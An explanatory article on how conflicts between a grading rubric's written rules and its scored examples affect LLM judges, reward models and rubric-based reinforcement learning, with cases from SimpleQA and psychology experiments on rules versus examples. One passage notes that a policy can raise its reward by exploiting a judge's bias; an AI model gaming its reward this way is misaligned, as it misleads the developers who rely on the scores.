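# When a grading rubric's worked examples disagree with its written rules

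## What is in a grading rubric, and how does it train a model?

A grading rubric is a document that tells a grader how to score a piece of work. Teachers and examination boards write rubrics so that different markers will give the same essay roughly the same mark. AI developers use them for a similar reason. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, will answer almost any question, and for most questions no program can check whether the answer is good, so a grader has to judge it. The grader may be a labeler, a person paid to score or compare answers, or an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the rubric and the answer in its prompt and returns a score. Developers then use the scores to train other models, so a mistake in the rubric can change how a model behaves for users who will never see the rubric.

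### The parts of a rubric

A rubric consists mostly of written rules, or criteria, which state in general terms what earns or loses points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric asks for one overall score. An analytic rubric asks for a separate score on each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and organisation, and an atomic rubric breaks the job into yes-or-no questions. Atomic criteria can be very specific. For *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 test problems, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) asked their experts for criteria that a judge could apply without seeing the reference answer. "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" meets that requirement, but it wouldn't if it left out the number.

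If a rule allows more than two outcomes, the rubric also needs score levels, with a description of each. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) includes a rubric-writing prompt that requires five bands on a ten-point scale, from 1–2 to 9–10, each with its own criteria.

A rubric can also include worked examples, which are sample answers shown with the scores they should receive. Professional essay graders call them anchor papers. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics from a public collection of more than 21,000 student essays. The overall-score rubrics it uses contain between 10 and 18 examples each, and for two of its three essay questions, the examples come with an explanation of the score.

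Finally, a rubric may include tie-break instructions for cases that the rules leave open, such as whether an answer passes if it meets only half of a two-part criterion. Under a judge prompt in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an answer passes only if it meets every part. A designer could add a similar instruction stating whether the rules or the examples take precedence.

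### Why designers include both rules and examples

A rule such as "reward relevant detail" doesn't specify how much detail earns a 4. A scored example does, at least for similar answers. But the score alone doesn't show which of the answer's features, such as its length, tone or number of facts, the designer had in mind, so the grader also needs the rule.

Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026), in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, tested how an LLM grader performs without its scored examples or its detailed rubric. They built the grader for healthcare admission interviews, then tried it on two sets of student essays. They measured its agreement with human raters by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalizes large misses more than small ones. On one essay question, agreement was 0.663 with a detailed rubric and three scored examples,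 0.503 without the examples, and 0.543 with the examples but a generic rubric. On the other question, the figures were 0.638, 0.508 and 0.561. Both times, removing the examples reduced agreement more than replacing the detailed rubric did, although the comparison slightly favors the examples because a generic rubric still contains some rules.

In the interview data, the examples may have mattered so much because the models tended to score too high, and a set with one low, one middling and one high answer gave them reference points along the scale. Examples from only one end of the scale worked worse. Using four or five examples also worked worse, because the predicted scores drifted towards the score of the last example in the prompt.

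Other measurements show smaller and less consistent gains. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that brief examples inside the criteria improved agreement between LLM judges and humans by 3 to 4% on yes-or-no grading. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading toolkit, had a judge make 819 yes-or-no decisions about university chemistry answers. Five scored examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 decisions improving and 32 getting worse. They also tested three judges on chatbot conversations, where removing the examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 2.7 percentage points for two judges and raised it by 2.1 for the third, with a single run of each.

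These numbers don't measure what examples do when they contradict the rules. In the essay and chemistry tests, the examples were real answers scored by human graders working on the same task, so they presumably agreed with the rules most of the time. Student work is also only partly similar to the answers that AI systems produce. The studies do explain why a sensible designer would want both rules and examples in a rubric, which makes it possible for the two to disagree.

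### A rubric that disagrees with itself

Suppose a company wants to score answers to factual questions from 1 to 5, and writes three rules:

- A correct answer that covers only the main point scores 3.
- Any false statement caps the score at 2.
- Length itself earns nothing.

The company prints one worked example below the rules. It is a long, detailed answer with one false statement, and its score is 4. Perhaps whoever chose it missed the false statement, or noticed it and felt the detail made up for it. The rubric has no instruction on whether to follow the rules or the example when they conflict.

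Suppose a user asks how high Mount Everest is. One answer gives only the height, 8,849 metres. It scores 3 under the first rule. A second answer gives the same height and adds that the mountain stands on the border between Nepal and China, that climbers first reached the summit in 1953, and that it belongs to the Karakoram range. The last claim is false, since Everest is in the Himalayas, so this answer can score no more than 2 under the second rule. But it closely resembles the worked example, so a grader who goes by resemblance will give it a 4.

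The long answer is therefore a conflict item, an answer on which the written rules and the worked examples imply different verdicts. The grader's choice between them also determines which of the two answers ranks higher. A grader who follows the rules scores the short answer higher, 3 to 2, while one who follows the example scores the long answer higher, 4 to 3.

A conscientious grader might end up in the second group, because the worked example is the only part of the rubric that describes an answer worth 4 or 5.

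### The first route: preference labels and a reward model

The older way to train a model on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A labeler reads the two Everest answers, uses the rubric to decide which is better, and records the choice as a preference label. An LLM judge can do the same job, either by comparing the answers directly or by scoring each one and choosing the one with the higher score.

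After collecting many such labels, the developer fits a reward model, a model that predicts how highly a grader would score an answer. For any answer A it produces a number, r(A). The labels contain only choices between pairs, though, so the developer needs a way to get from two numbers to a choice. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

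Suppose the reward model gives the long answer (A) a reward of 2 and the short answer (B) a reward of 1. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that a grader prefers the long answer is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Rewards of 7 and 6 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the gap.

To fit the reward model, the developer runs this calculation backwards, adjusting the model until its predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If graders favour the long answer in four out of five pairs like this one, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If they favour the short answer in four out of five, the gap is about -1.39. In the usual set-up, the reward model never receives the rubric. It learns from answers and labels, so it cannot distinguish labels based on the second rule from labels based on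 the worked example.

The last step trains the policy, the model that will eventually answer users. The policy writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the policy differs too much from the model they started with. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also describes a shortcut, direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model.

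### The second route: the rubric score as the reward

On the newer route there are no preference labels and no reward model that learns from them. While the policy is training, an LLM judge scores each of its answers against the rubric, and that score is the reward. Shan and Shao write the score as a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here each s is the judge's verdict on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that add up to 1 and verdicts of 0 or 1, so a perfect answer scores 1.

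Suppose the company turns its factual rubric into a checklist, with a weight of 0.5 for getting the main point right, 0.3 for containing no false statement and 0.2 for useful detail. The long Everest answer passes the first and third items and scores 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. The short answer passes the first and second and scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8.

The choice of weights can determine whether the reward favors a true answer over a false one. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally, so the reward is the fraction passed. Both Everest answers would then score two thirds, and training would not favor the true one. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) raise the general problem that adding up points can give the same reward to different patterns of success and failure.

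A plain sum also handles a rule like "any false statement caps the score at 2" poorly. In the checklist above, the false statement lowers the score by 0.3, even if the company meant it to override everything else. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) criticizes weighted sums for this and proposes writing rubrics as short computer programs, which can easily express an override. *V-Rubrics* (2026) keeps the sum but adds a veto, so an answer loses its credit if the judge confirms any failure on a list.

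Alternatively, the company can keep its five levels. The judge in *ActReview* (2026) scores each requirement from 1 to 5, and the developers rescale the scores to a 0-to-1 range. If a 1 becomes 0, a 5 becomes 1 and the rest are evenly spaced, the short Everest answer gets 0.5. The long one gets 0.25 from a judge that follows the rules and 0.75 from a judge that follows the worked example.

The policy learns from how the rewards for different answers compare. Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to the same question. For each answer, the algorithm takes the reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of just our two answers, the long one gets −1 under the rule-following judge and +1 under the example-following judge. Training would discourage such answers in the first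 case and encourage them equally strongly in the second. Real groups are larger (Yu and colleagues sample eight answers per question), so one answer seldom has this much influence.

### Rubric rewards in 2026

The second route is already in serious use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, states that the developers dropped the conventional reward model for tasks whose results are hard to verify. They instead assembled rubric-guided training data and had the policy itself do the judging.

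Academic groups do the same on a smaller scale. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health questions, with rubric scores as the reward, and tested it on 500 others against physician-written criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a four-billion-parameter model to follow complicated instructions, and the judging cost about $12. The model's average rubric score on the validation questions rose from 0.756 to 0.795. That gain is probably a generous estimate, because they used the same questions to pick the best point in training. When a different judge scored fresh answers, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be chance.

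Because there is no separate reward model to fit, the reward depends on how the judge interprets the rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with each of five judges, and the results varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and the policy can raise its reward by exploiting the bias.

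*RubricArmor* and *EvoRubrics* (2026) define a rubric as a set of criteria, weighted in *EvoRubrics*, with no scored answers included, so a rubric of this kind can't have the company's problem in the Everest case. The problem arises when someone adds scored answers to the judge's prompt, as Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit allows, or gives labelers a guideline that contains examples. It can also arise while the rubric is being written. The rubric-writing prompt in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* supplies an objective and a set of scored answers, and requires the new rubric to stick to the objective and match the trend of the scores. It marks both requirements as important without ranking them.

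## When do a rule and an example really disagree?

In the Everest rubric, the clash is easy to spot because the worked example's score is above the cap for answers with a false statement. Other clashes are harder to recognise, because graders may learn the wrong lesson from the examples even when every printed score is right. An example can also look wrong when it only settles something the rules left open.

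### A definition

Let R(x) be the set of scores that the written rules permit for an answer x. The short Everest answer is correct and covers only the main point, so R(x) = {3}. The long answer puts Everest in the wrong mountain range, so R(x) = {1, 2}. R(x) has to be a set because the rules can permit more than one score for the same answer.

A worked example is a pair (e, s), where e is an answer and s is the score printed with it. The example directly contradicts the rules if s is not in R(e). The company's example does, because s = 4 and R(e) = {1, 2}. A reader can find a direct contradiction using only the rules and the example.

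Examples can also disagree with the rules by implication. Graders use examples to score answers that aren't in the rubric. Let E(x) be the score a particular grader would give answer x from the examples alone. The examples disagree with the rules by implication if the rules permit every printed score, but E(x) falls outside R(x) for some other answer x.

Reading a rubric can't fully settle whether it has a disagreement by implication, because that also depends on what people or models pick up from the examples. Any handful of examples fits countless patterns, including irrelevant ones (perhaps every answer that scored a 4 mentions a mountain). Some of those patterns will always break a rule, but they do no harm if no grader adopts them.

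### How the disagreement arises

The simplest cause is a plainly wrong score, like the 4 on the company's example.

An example can also be left over from an earlier version of the rules. Suppose the rubric once took off one point for each false statement, so a detailed answer with one mistake deserved a 4. Later the company introduces the cap at 2 and forgets to rescore the example. The outdated score looks just like a scoring slip, but any other old example with a false statement is probably wrong too. This can easily happen because developers often edit rules and examples separately. For instance, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept an older benchmark's grading scheme, added a label, and changed the examples to suit its own data. An interview study, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), lists contradictory guidelines and guidelines passed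 between teams without proper documentation among the causes of inconsistent labels.

Sometimes an example has the right score but gives the wrong reason for it. Suppose the company prints the short Everest answer with the correct score of 3 and the note "Accurate, but too short for a 4." Under the rules, length earns nothing, and the answer scores 3 because it covers only the main point. A grader who relies on the note could give a 4 to an answer that spends a whole paragraph on the height and adds nothing else, even though the rules permit only a 3.

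A skewed selection can have the same effect without any notes. Suppose the company prints six correctly scored examples, and the three with a 4 or 5 are all several paragraphs long while the others are a sentence or two. This could easily happen by accident, because fuller answers tend to be longer. One grader may conclude that detail earns points, and another that length does. The examples fit both conclusions because none of them is long without being detailed.

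### Cases that only look like a disagreement

A rubric can be unclear without contradicting itself. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), a study of code-writing models, sorts unclear task descriptions into ambiguous, contradictory and incomplete ones, and the same categories are useful for rubrics.

The company's rules don't define what earns a 4 or a 5. If the company prints a long, fully accurate answer with a 5, that example fills the gap, and a grader who gives a similar answer a 5 breaks no rule.

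An example can also narrow a vague word. Suppose a rubric's worked example gives a 3 to an answer that states Everest's height as "about 8,850 metres". Without the example, a strict grader might call the rounded figure a false statement, which would cap the score at 2. Both readings are reasonable, so R(e) is {1, 2, 3}, and the example selects the lenient one. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish vague terms, which have one meaning with a fuzzy boundary (such as "tall"), from ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings. A well-chosen example can help clarify both kinds of term.

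An example that clarifies a rule may not look helpful to a grader who has already settled on a different reading. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe a criterion that required a poem to avoid alliteration. Their LLM judge flagged the words "his heart". They fixed this by rewriting the criterion to cover only repeated stressed consonants at the start of words. Adding a sample poem that contained "his heart" and was marked as a pass might also have worked, but a judge using the original reading could have treated that mark as a mistake.

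Finally, two written rules can conflict. Suppose the company adds a rule that useful detail guarantees at least a 3. The long Everest answer now needs at least 3 and at most 2, so R(x) is empty. Any score printed beside the answer would count as a direct contradiction, even though no other score would fix the problem. The definition should therefore apply only where R(x) contains at least one score. Where R(x) is empty, the company has to rank the two rules or rewrite one. An example can at most suggest which rule the company meant to take priority.

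### Why one example affects many answers

The company's worked example covers only one answer, but a grader who relies on it will give about a 4 to every long, detailed answer with one false statement, so each of those answers is a conflict item. A pair of answers is also a conflict item if the rules and the examples rank the two differently, as with the two Everest answers. A grader's example-following rate is the share of conflict items on which the grader gives the verdict implied by the examples.

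One example can reverse many preference labels. Suppose 15% of a model's answers are long, detailed and wrong about one thing. A grader who follows the rules gives them a 2, and one who follows the example gives them a 4. Another 50% are short, correct answers that score 3, and the remaining 35% score 1 or 5 either way. If labelers compare random pairs, the example reverses the preference label whenever a long, flawed answer is paired with a short, correct one, which happens in 2 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 15% of pairs. Pairs of long, flawed answers are unaffected because both scores change by the same amount.

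The number of conflict items depends heavily on what the model writes. If its long answers almost never contain mistakes, there will be few such items, and the contradiction could go unnoticed in the rubric for years.

### Contradictions in published grading prompts

The grading prompt for SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, directly contradicts itself. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes the full prompt. An LLM judge compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Like a rubric, the prompt combines rules and examples, but it uses three labels instead of a numerical scale, and the benchmark is used to test models, not train them.

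One rule requires a numerical answer to be "correct to the last significant figure" of the reference. In the example directly after it, the reference is 120k, and answers of 124k and 115k are accepted but 113k is rejected. A reader could wonder whether the final zero in 120k is significant. The example narrows the rule by showing that it isn't, since 124k and 115k both round to 120k, while 113k rounds to 110k.

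A few lines later, the prompt gives a question about the height in metres of Jason Wei, the paper's first author. The reference is 1.73 m, and the prompt counts "1.75" as correct. This reference has no final zero to argue about, so the rule permits only "incorrect". The explanation beside the example is that the answer can leave out "metres" because the question already specifies the unit. Whoever wrote it was presumably thinking about units and didn't check the number. Wei and colleagues don't mention the conflict.

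The disagreement probably did little damage. Wei and colleagues found that 15.3% of the reference answers are numbers, so the rule applies to about 660 questions, but the rule and the example conflict only on near misses such as 1.75. When they read 300 graded answers by hand, they disagreed with the judge on two.

Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed the contradiction in *SimpleQA Verified* by replacing the significant-figure rule with an acceptable range for each numerical question. For the height question the range is 1.72 to 1.74, and the example now accepts "1.74". They say they wanted to grade approximate numbers more reliably, and they list several answers whose grades changed. One gives 8,333 United Nations volunteers where the reference is 8,282. Under the old prompt this is arguably a conflict item, because it is wrong by the rule but off by only 0.6%, while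 the accepted "1.75" is off by 1.2%. The judge marked it incorrect, as the rule required. But Haas and colleagues chose this case to show the effect of their revision, so it isn't evidence of how often the judge follows examples.

The original prompt is still in use. Two 2026 papers on AI agents, *Cycle-Consistent Search* and *MEMENTO*, reprint it with the significant-figure rule.

*KoSimpleQA*, a Korean version of the benchmark, kept an old example that conflicts with its new rules. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) started from Google's prompt and found that the judge marked too many bad answers as "not attempted". They added rules that reserve this label for answers that admit ignorance and offer no guess or explanation, so a hesitant attempt is now incorrect. In the old example, a model names Malia as one of Barack Obama's two children and admits that it isn't sure about the other. The new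 rules make this partial answer incorrect, but the example still labels it "not attempted".

The prompt also keeps an older rule that counts an answer as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one. Under the new rules, the same answer is incorrect, and the prompt doesn't rank the two. An inherited example with three guesses follows the older rule, so its disagreement with the new rules comes from a conflict between the rules themselves.

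Even so, the revised prompt worked much better. On one model's answers, the judge's agreement with human experts about which were incorrect and which were not attempted rose from 75.27% to 97.58%. Perhaps few of those answers were conflict items, or perhaps the judge resolved them as the experts would have. The agreement figures don't show which explanation is correct.

Coding benchmarks give a rough idea of how often such slips occur elsewhere. *The Fault in our Stars* (2024) found incorrect sample inputs and outputs in about 1% of the prompts in two of them, HumanEval and MXEval. The rate in rubrics could well be higher, because rubric writers have no way to check an example that is as simple as running code.

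### Two hard cases

Suppose the company prints a detailed, entirely accurate answer about Everest and scores it 1. Nearly everyone would call that a mistake, but no rule clearly forbids it. The rules set a score for answers that cover only the main point and a cap for answers with false statements, and this answer is neither. Read literally, the rules permit any score from 1 to 5, so the example doesn't contradict them. A sensible reader will reason that if covering only the main point earns a 3, covering more can't earn less, so R(e) is {3, 4, 5} and the example does contradict the rules. The second reading is more useful because graders don't look for loopholes, but it makes R(x) depend on what competent readers take the rules to imply, which can vary from reader to reader.

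Readers could disagree about whether one example in the SimpleQA prompt contradicts its rules. The question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the reference is "Malia and Sasha", and the prompt marks the answer "Malia." as incorrect. Wei and colleagues define an incorrect answer as one that contradicts the reference, and they count a merely incomplete answer as not attempted. One reader may argue that Malia is one of the children, so the answer is only incomplete and the example contradicts the rules. Another may reply that giving one name when asked about "children" implies that there is only one child, which contradicts the reference.

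The second reader can point to the example in which the model names Malia and admits that it isn't sure about the other child. The original prompt marks that answer as not attempted, and treating the two answers differently makes sense if the admission removes the false implication. But this evidence comes from another example, so it can't show what the rules permit on their own.

One way to handle such cases is to give each reader a separate R(x). *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating tasks in which more than one rating can be right. It compares asking raters for a single choice with asking them for every option they find reasonable. It also separates the set of options a rater would consistently endorse when working carefully from the set the rater actually marks, which may include mistakes. R(x) can be the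 first of these sets, for a reader who has seen the rules but not the examples.

The contradiction is firm if every careful reader would place the printed score outside that set. If only some would, as seems likely with "Malia.", the rule is unclear, and the example may be good evidence of what its writer meant. Anyone measuring an example-following rate should use only firm cases, because otherwise a grader who reads the rule differently will seem to have ignored it.

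## Can people apply a clear rule without being swayed by its examples?

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the grader's problem by teaching people a rule that sorts every item correctly, showing them some examples, and then testing whether a new item's resemblance to those examples affects how people sort it. In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater distinguish rules from similarity by how a person matches stored knowledge with a new item. Roughly, someone using a rule checks only the features the rule mentions, while someone using similarity compares the whole item with others they remember.

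In most of these experiments the examples fit the rule, so they don't contradict it directly. They can conflict with it only indirectly, when a new item looks like an example but belongs in a different category under the rule.

### Builders and diggers

Scott Allen and Lee Brooks published the best-known experiment in 1991, in *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule*. People sorted drawings of imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, by Thibaut and Gelaes, reproduces one version of the rule. An animal was a builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Otherwise it was a digger. Psychologists call this an additive rule because it depends on how many of the features an animal has. Other features, such as neck length, varied but didn't matter.

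Noelle describes the procedure in *On the Normativity of Failing to Recall Valid Advice*. People practised sorting eight animals, five times each, and learned the right answer after every attempt. They then sorted eight new animals, mixed in with the old ones, without feedback. Each new animal matched a practice animal except in whether it had spots.

The spots affected the category for half of the new animals. Suppose a practice animal has six legs, spots and a round body, and is a builder because it has two of the three features. The matching new animal has six legs and a round body but no spots, so it's a digger, even though it looks almost exactly like a builder that people have already seen five times.

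People sorted about 80% of the new animals correctly when the twin belonged to the same category, but only about 55% when it belonged to the opposite one. There were only two categories, so every mistake on an animal with an opposite-category twin put the animal in the twin's category. The example-following rate on these conflict items was therefore about 45%. The examples probably don't explain all of these mistakes, since people also got about 20% wrong when the twin was in the same category. Even when people answered correctly, they took longer if the twin was in the opposite category.

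The closest equivalent in a rubric would be an accurate, detailed example answer about Everest that is scored 5, and a new answer that repeats it almost word for word but gets one date wrong. Because of that error, the new answer can score no more than 2, but a labeler who remembers the example might still give it a 5.

In *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, a doctoral thesis on the same task, Allen (1990) found that people usually noticed their mistakes straight away, so they hadn't given up on the rule. Concentrating on accuracy made them much slower but didn't remove the effect. When Allen asked what had caused their errors, fewer than half mentioned resemblance to the practice animals. If labelers are similar, they may not be able to say reliably which part of a rubric they used.

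People could avoid using resemblance when it misled them about nearly every animal. But they had more trouble with an animal that looked almost identical to one in the opposite category when most of the animals around it were familiar. This is worrying for rubrics, because the rules and examples may conflict on only a small minority of answers, and the examples may be a good guide to the rest.

### Were the new animals equally hard?

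Thibaut and Gelaes noticed that some of the new animals were harder than others, even for someone with no memory of the practice animals. Suppose a person checks the features in the rule's order, with spots last. If the legs and body point to the same category, the person can stop there, because the spots can't change the answer. If they point to different categories, the spots determine the answer, so an animal and its twin always belong to opposite categories. The animals that people got wrong more often were therefore also the ones that needed an extra check.

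Animals with all three builder features, or none of them, caused a similar problem. They are easy to sort because all their features indicate the same category, and their twin always belongs to that category too.

Thibaut and Gelaes dealt with both problems by moving spots to the middle of the rule and comparing only animals that needed all three checks. They tested 24 students on the drawings from a 1993 follow-up by Glenn Regehr and Brooks. The error rate was 10% for animals with an opposite-category twin and 6% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. With the remaining animals included, the rates were 16% and 3%. Unequal difficulty could therefore explain part of the earlier results. It may not explain everything, because Regehr and Brooks had mixed practice animals into the test, which would have helped people remember them, while Thibaut and Gelaes showed only four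 of them at the start.

Their second experiment kept the controls but used twins that differed in body shape instead of spots. Rounding off an angular body changes a drawing less than adding spots all over it. Ten students briefly saw each practice animal with both possible twins and picked the body-shape twin as the closer match 76% of the time. Twenty other students then did the sorting task and misclassified 45% of the animals with an opposite-category twin, compared with 3% of the others.

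Examples do sway people, but the effect seems to depend on a very close resemblance. In both experiments the twins shared four features out of five, and only the twins that looked more alike produced a clear effect. The resemblance doesn't have to involve the whole picture, though. When Thibaut and Gelaes cut the animals into parts and scattered them around the screen, people still made more errors if the twin was in the opposite category (32% against 17%).

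Throughout these later experiments, the students had the rule in front of them on a sheet of paper, much as a labeler has a rubric, so they didn't need to recall it. This fits poorly with Noelle's explanation of the original result, that people recall a similar example instead of the rule, although the students may have stopped looking at the sheet. Noelle's computer model of an ideal memory at first recalled the rule every time and made no such mistakes. It behaved like people only after Noelle added a mechanism for rehearsal.

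### Resemblance that has nothing to do with the rule

Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002), in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, raised a different objection to the builders and diggers task. They argued that an additive rule makes people likely to judge by resemblance. An animal with all three features is an ideal builder, so "at least two out of three" amounts to "close enough to the ideal". The rule might also be complicated enough that people who struggle with it fall back on the examples.

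Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, built four experiments around a rule that requires every feature it mentions. Their drawings were abstract figures with six parts, and a figure belonged to the category only if it had a curly line on top, a cross in the middle and triangles pointing downwards on either side. People read the rule, looked at 12 figures that obeyed it, three times each, and then judged 96 new figures.

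Half of the new figures fit the rule and half didn't. Within each half, some closely resembled the examples and some didn't, and this resemblance depended only on parts that were irrelevant to the rule. Someone who relied on resemblance alone would therefore be right only half the time.

People mostly applied the rule correctly, with average error rates of 5 to 9% in Brumby and Hahn's *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017). But among figures that obeyed the rule, people were faster to accept the ones that resembled the examples. The difference was 62 milliseconds in the first experiment and 114 milliseconds in one where people learned after every answer whether they were right.

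The 2002 paper, which seems to describe the first of the four experiments, breaks down the errors. The 42 people in the analysis wrongly rejected 4.6% of the rule-obeying figures that resembled the examples and 6.1% of those that didn't. Hahn and colleagues found this small difference statistically reliable. They found no clear effect of similarity on errors or on the speed of accepting figures among 45 people who used a simpler rule, with only the triangle to check. In one of the 2010 experiments, however, they did find slower responses to the less similar figures with a one-feature rule.

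For rubrics, the important figures are those that resembled the examples but broke the rule, because a person swayed by the examples would accept them. People wrongly accepted 9.1% of these and 10.6% of the rule-breaking figures that looked less like the examples, so there is no sign that people were swayed by the resemblance. The 9.1% is far below the 45% error rates with the imaginary animals, even though each figure in the first group differed from one of the examples in only one of six parts. The stricter rule might explain the gap. The drawings might also explain it, because the figures were built from interchangeable shapes, while each animal had a distinctive look.

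Hahn and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the effects of similarity are "mandatory, non-strategic and not subject to conscious control". This seems to conflict with Allen's finding that people can avoid relying on resemblance when it is nearly always misleading. But Allen was describing a strategy for choosing answers, while much of the 2010 evidence concerns speed. A person could follow the rule despite a misleading example and still answer a fraction of a second more slowly because of it.

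### A rule route and an example route

Many psychologists explain such results by supposing that people have two ways of reaching a verdict, one through the rule and one through the examples. Brumby and Hahn tested a computer model of this kind, which John Anderson and Jonathan Betz had developed in 2001. For each new figure, the model takes one of two routes:

- On the rule route, it recalls the rule and checks the three features. It says yes if all three match and no otherwise. Occasionally it fails to recall the rule and guesses.
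- On the example route, it uses all six parts of the figure to search its memory for a similar example. It says yes if it finds one, since every example obeyed the rule, and no if it doesn't.

Similarity affects speed through the example route. Each stored example has an activation, A, which rises by 1 for every part that matches the new figure and falls by 1 for every part that doesn't. An example that matches on four parts out of six gets 4 − 2 = 2 from this comparison, on top of a boost for recent and frequent use. The time needed to recall it is:

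T = F × exp(−A)

Here F is a constant. Changing one mismatch to a match raises A by 2, which cuts recall time by about 86%. The rule route does not use the other three parts, so it produces almost no difference in speed.

The model chooses whichever route has the higher utility:

U = P × G − C

P is the route's estimated chance of giving a correct answer, G is the value of being correct, and C is the time the route takes. Suppose G is 10 seconds and C is one second for both routes. A rule route that is right 98% of the time has a utility of 8.8, and an example route that is right 50% of the time has a utility of 4. The model adds random noise to these utilities, so it still occasionally selects the example route.

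Brumby and Hahn ran the model with different levels of reliance on the example route. In the feedback condition, the percentages below are only starting values, because the model updates P after every answer.

| | Errors in 96 trials | Time saved on figures resembling the examples |
|---|---|---|
| People, no feedback | about 7 | 62 ms |
| Model, 10% example route | 7 | 46 ms |
| Model, 50% example route | 26 | 135 ms |
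| People, with feedback | about 4 | 114 ms |
| Model with feedback, starting at 10% | 4 | 34 ms |
| Model with feedback, starting at 50% | 15 | 95 ms |

Without feedback, a model that uses the example route on a tenth of the trials comes reasonably close to what people do. But among figures that fit the rule, people make fewer mistakes on those that resemble the examples, while the model makes equally many mistakes on both kinds.

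With feedback, the model no longer matches people's results. It learns that the example route is right only half the time, so it uses that route less and less. Its errors and the difference in speed both fall, because both come from the example route. In people, the errors fell but the difference in speed grew. To match the 114 milliseconds, the model would have to start with the example route on more than half of the trials, and it would then make several times as many errors as people did.

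Brumby and Hahn suspect that the examples help people find the features the rule mentions, before they apply the rule. They cite research in which people find an object faster when the objects around it are the same as before, even though they can't recognise those surroundings afterwards. Similarly, a familiar body and antenna might make it easier to spot the cross in the centre. The person would then apply the rule as usual and get the right answer slightly sooner.

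This explanation is still a conjecture. If it's correct, the speed effect matters little for grading, because a labeler who finds the relevant sentence faster in a familiar-looking answer will still score it correctly. The 45% error rates with near-identical animals are more worrying.

### A failed replication

The speed effect may also be fragile. McColeman (2012), in *The Influence of Salience and Similarity on Selective Attention*, repeated the three-feature task with new drawings and 79 students, but left eight out of the analysis because they seemed to answer at random. An eye tracker recorded which features the students looked at. With or without feedback, resemblance to the examples had no effect on accuracy, speed or how students divided their attention between relevant and irrelevant features.

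McColeman made the less similar figures by subtly warping features from the examples. In the earlier drawings, these figures had completely new shapes, whose novelty might have caught people's eyes and slowed them down. But a further experiment with bright, eye-catching irrelevant features didn't produce a slowdown either, so novelty doesn't seem to explain the earlier result. The warping may have been too subtle to make the figures feel unfamiliar. Since the effect disappeared with a new set of drawings, it may not appear in a new kind of task.

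### How much of this applies to rubrics?

Labelers mostly grade text, and Allen found no effect when the imaginary animals appeared as written lists of features. Thibaut and Gelaes suggest this is because printed words all look much alike, so one list doesn't bring another to mind. A full answer is more distinctive than a list because it has its own opening, structure and wording. It might well remind a labeler of a worked example, but these experiments didn't test that.

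The students also knew their examples well, having sorted them five times or looked at them three times. A labeler might read a worked example once and return to it only when unsure, which would probably weaken its influence. On the other hand, anyone can see whether an animal has spots, while finding a false statement may require research. People who can't easily apply a rule may rely more on the examples.

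The biggest difference is that the laboratory examples were correct, so a student could follow the rule without rejecting anything the experimenter had said. A labeler with the Everest rubric has to decide whether the printed 4 is a mistake. Some labelers might trust the 4 because someone at the company chose it and because, as Noelle points out, teachers' rules often have unstated exceptions. Others might stop trusting the examples altogether. The experiments with animals and abstract figures can't show which reaction is more common.

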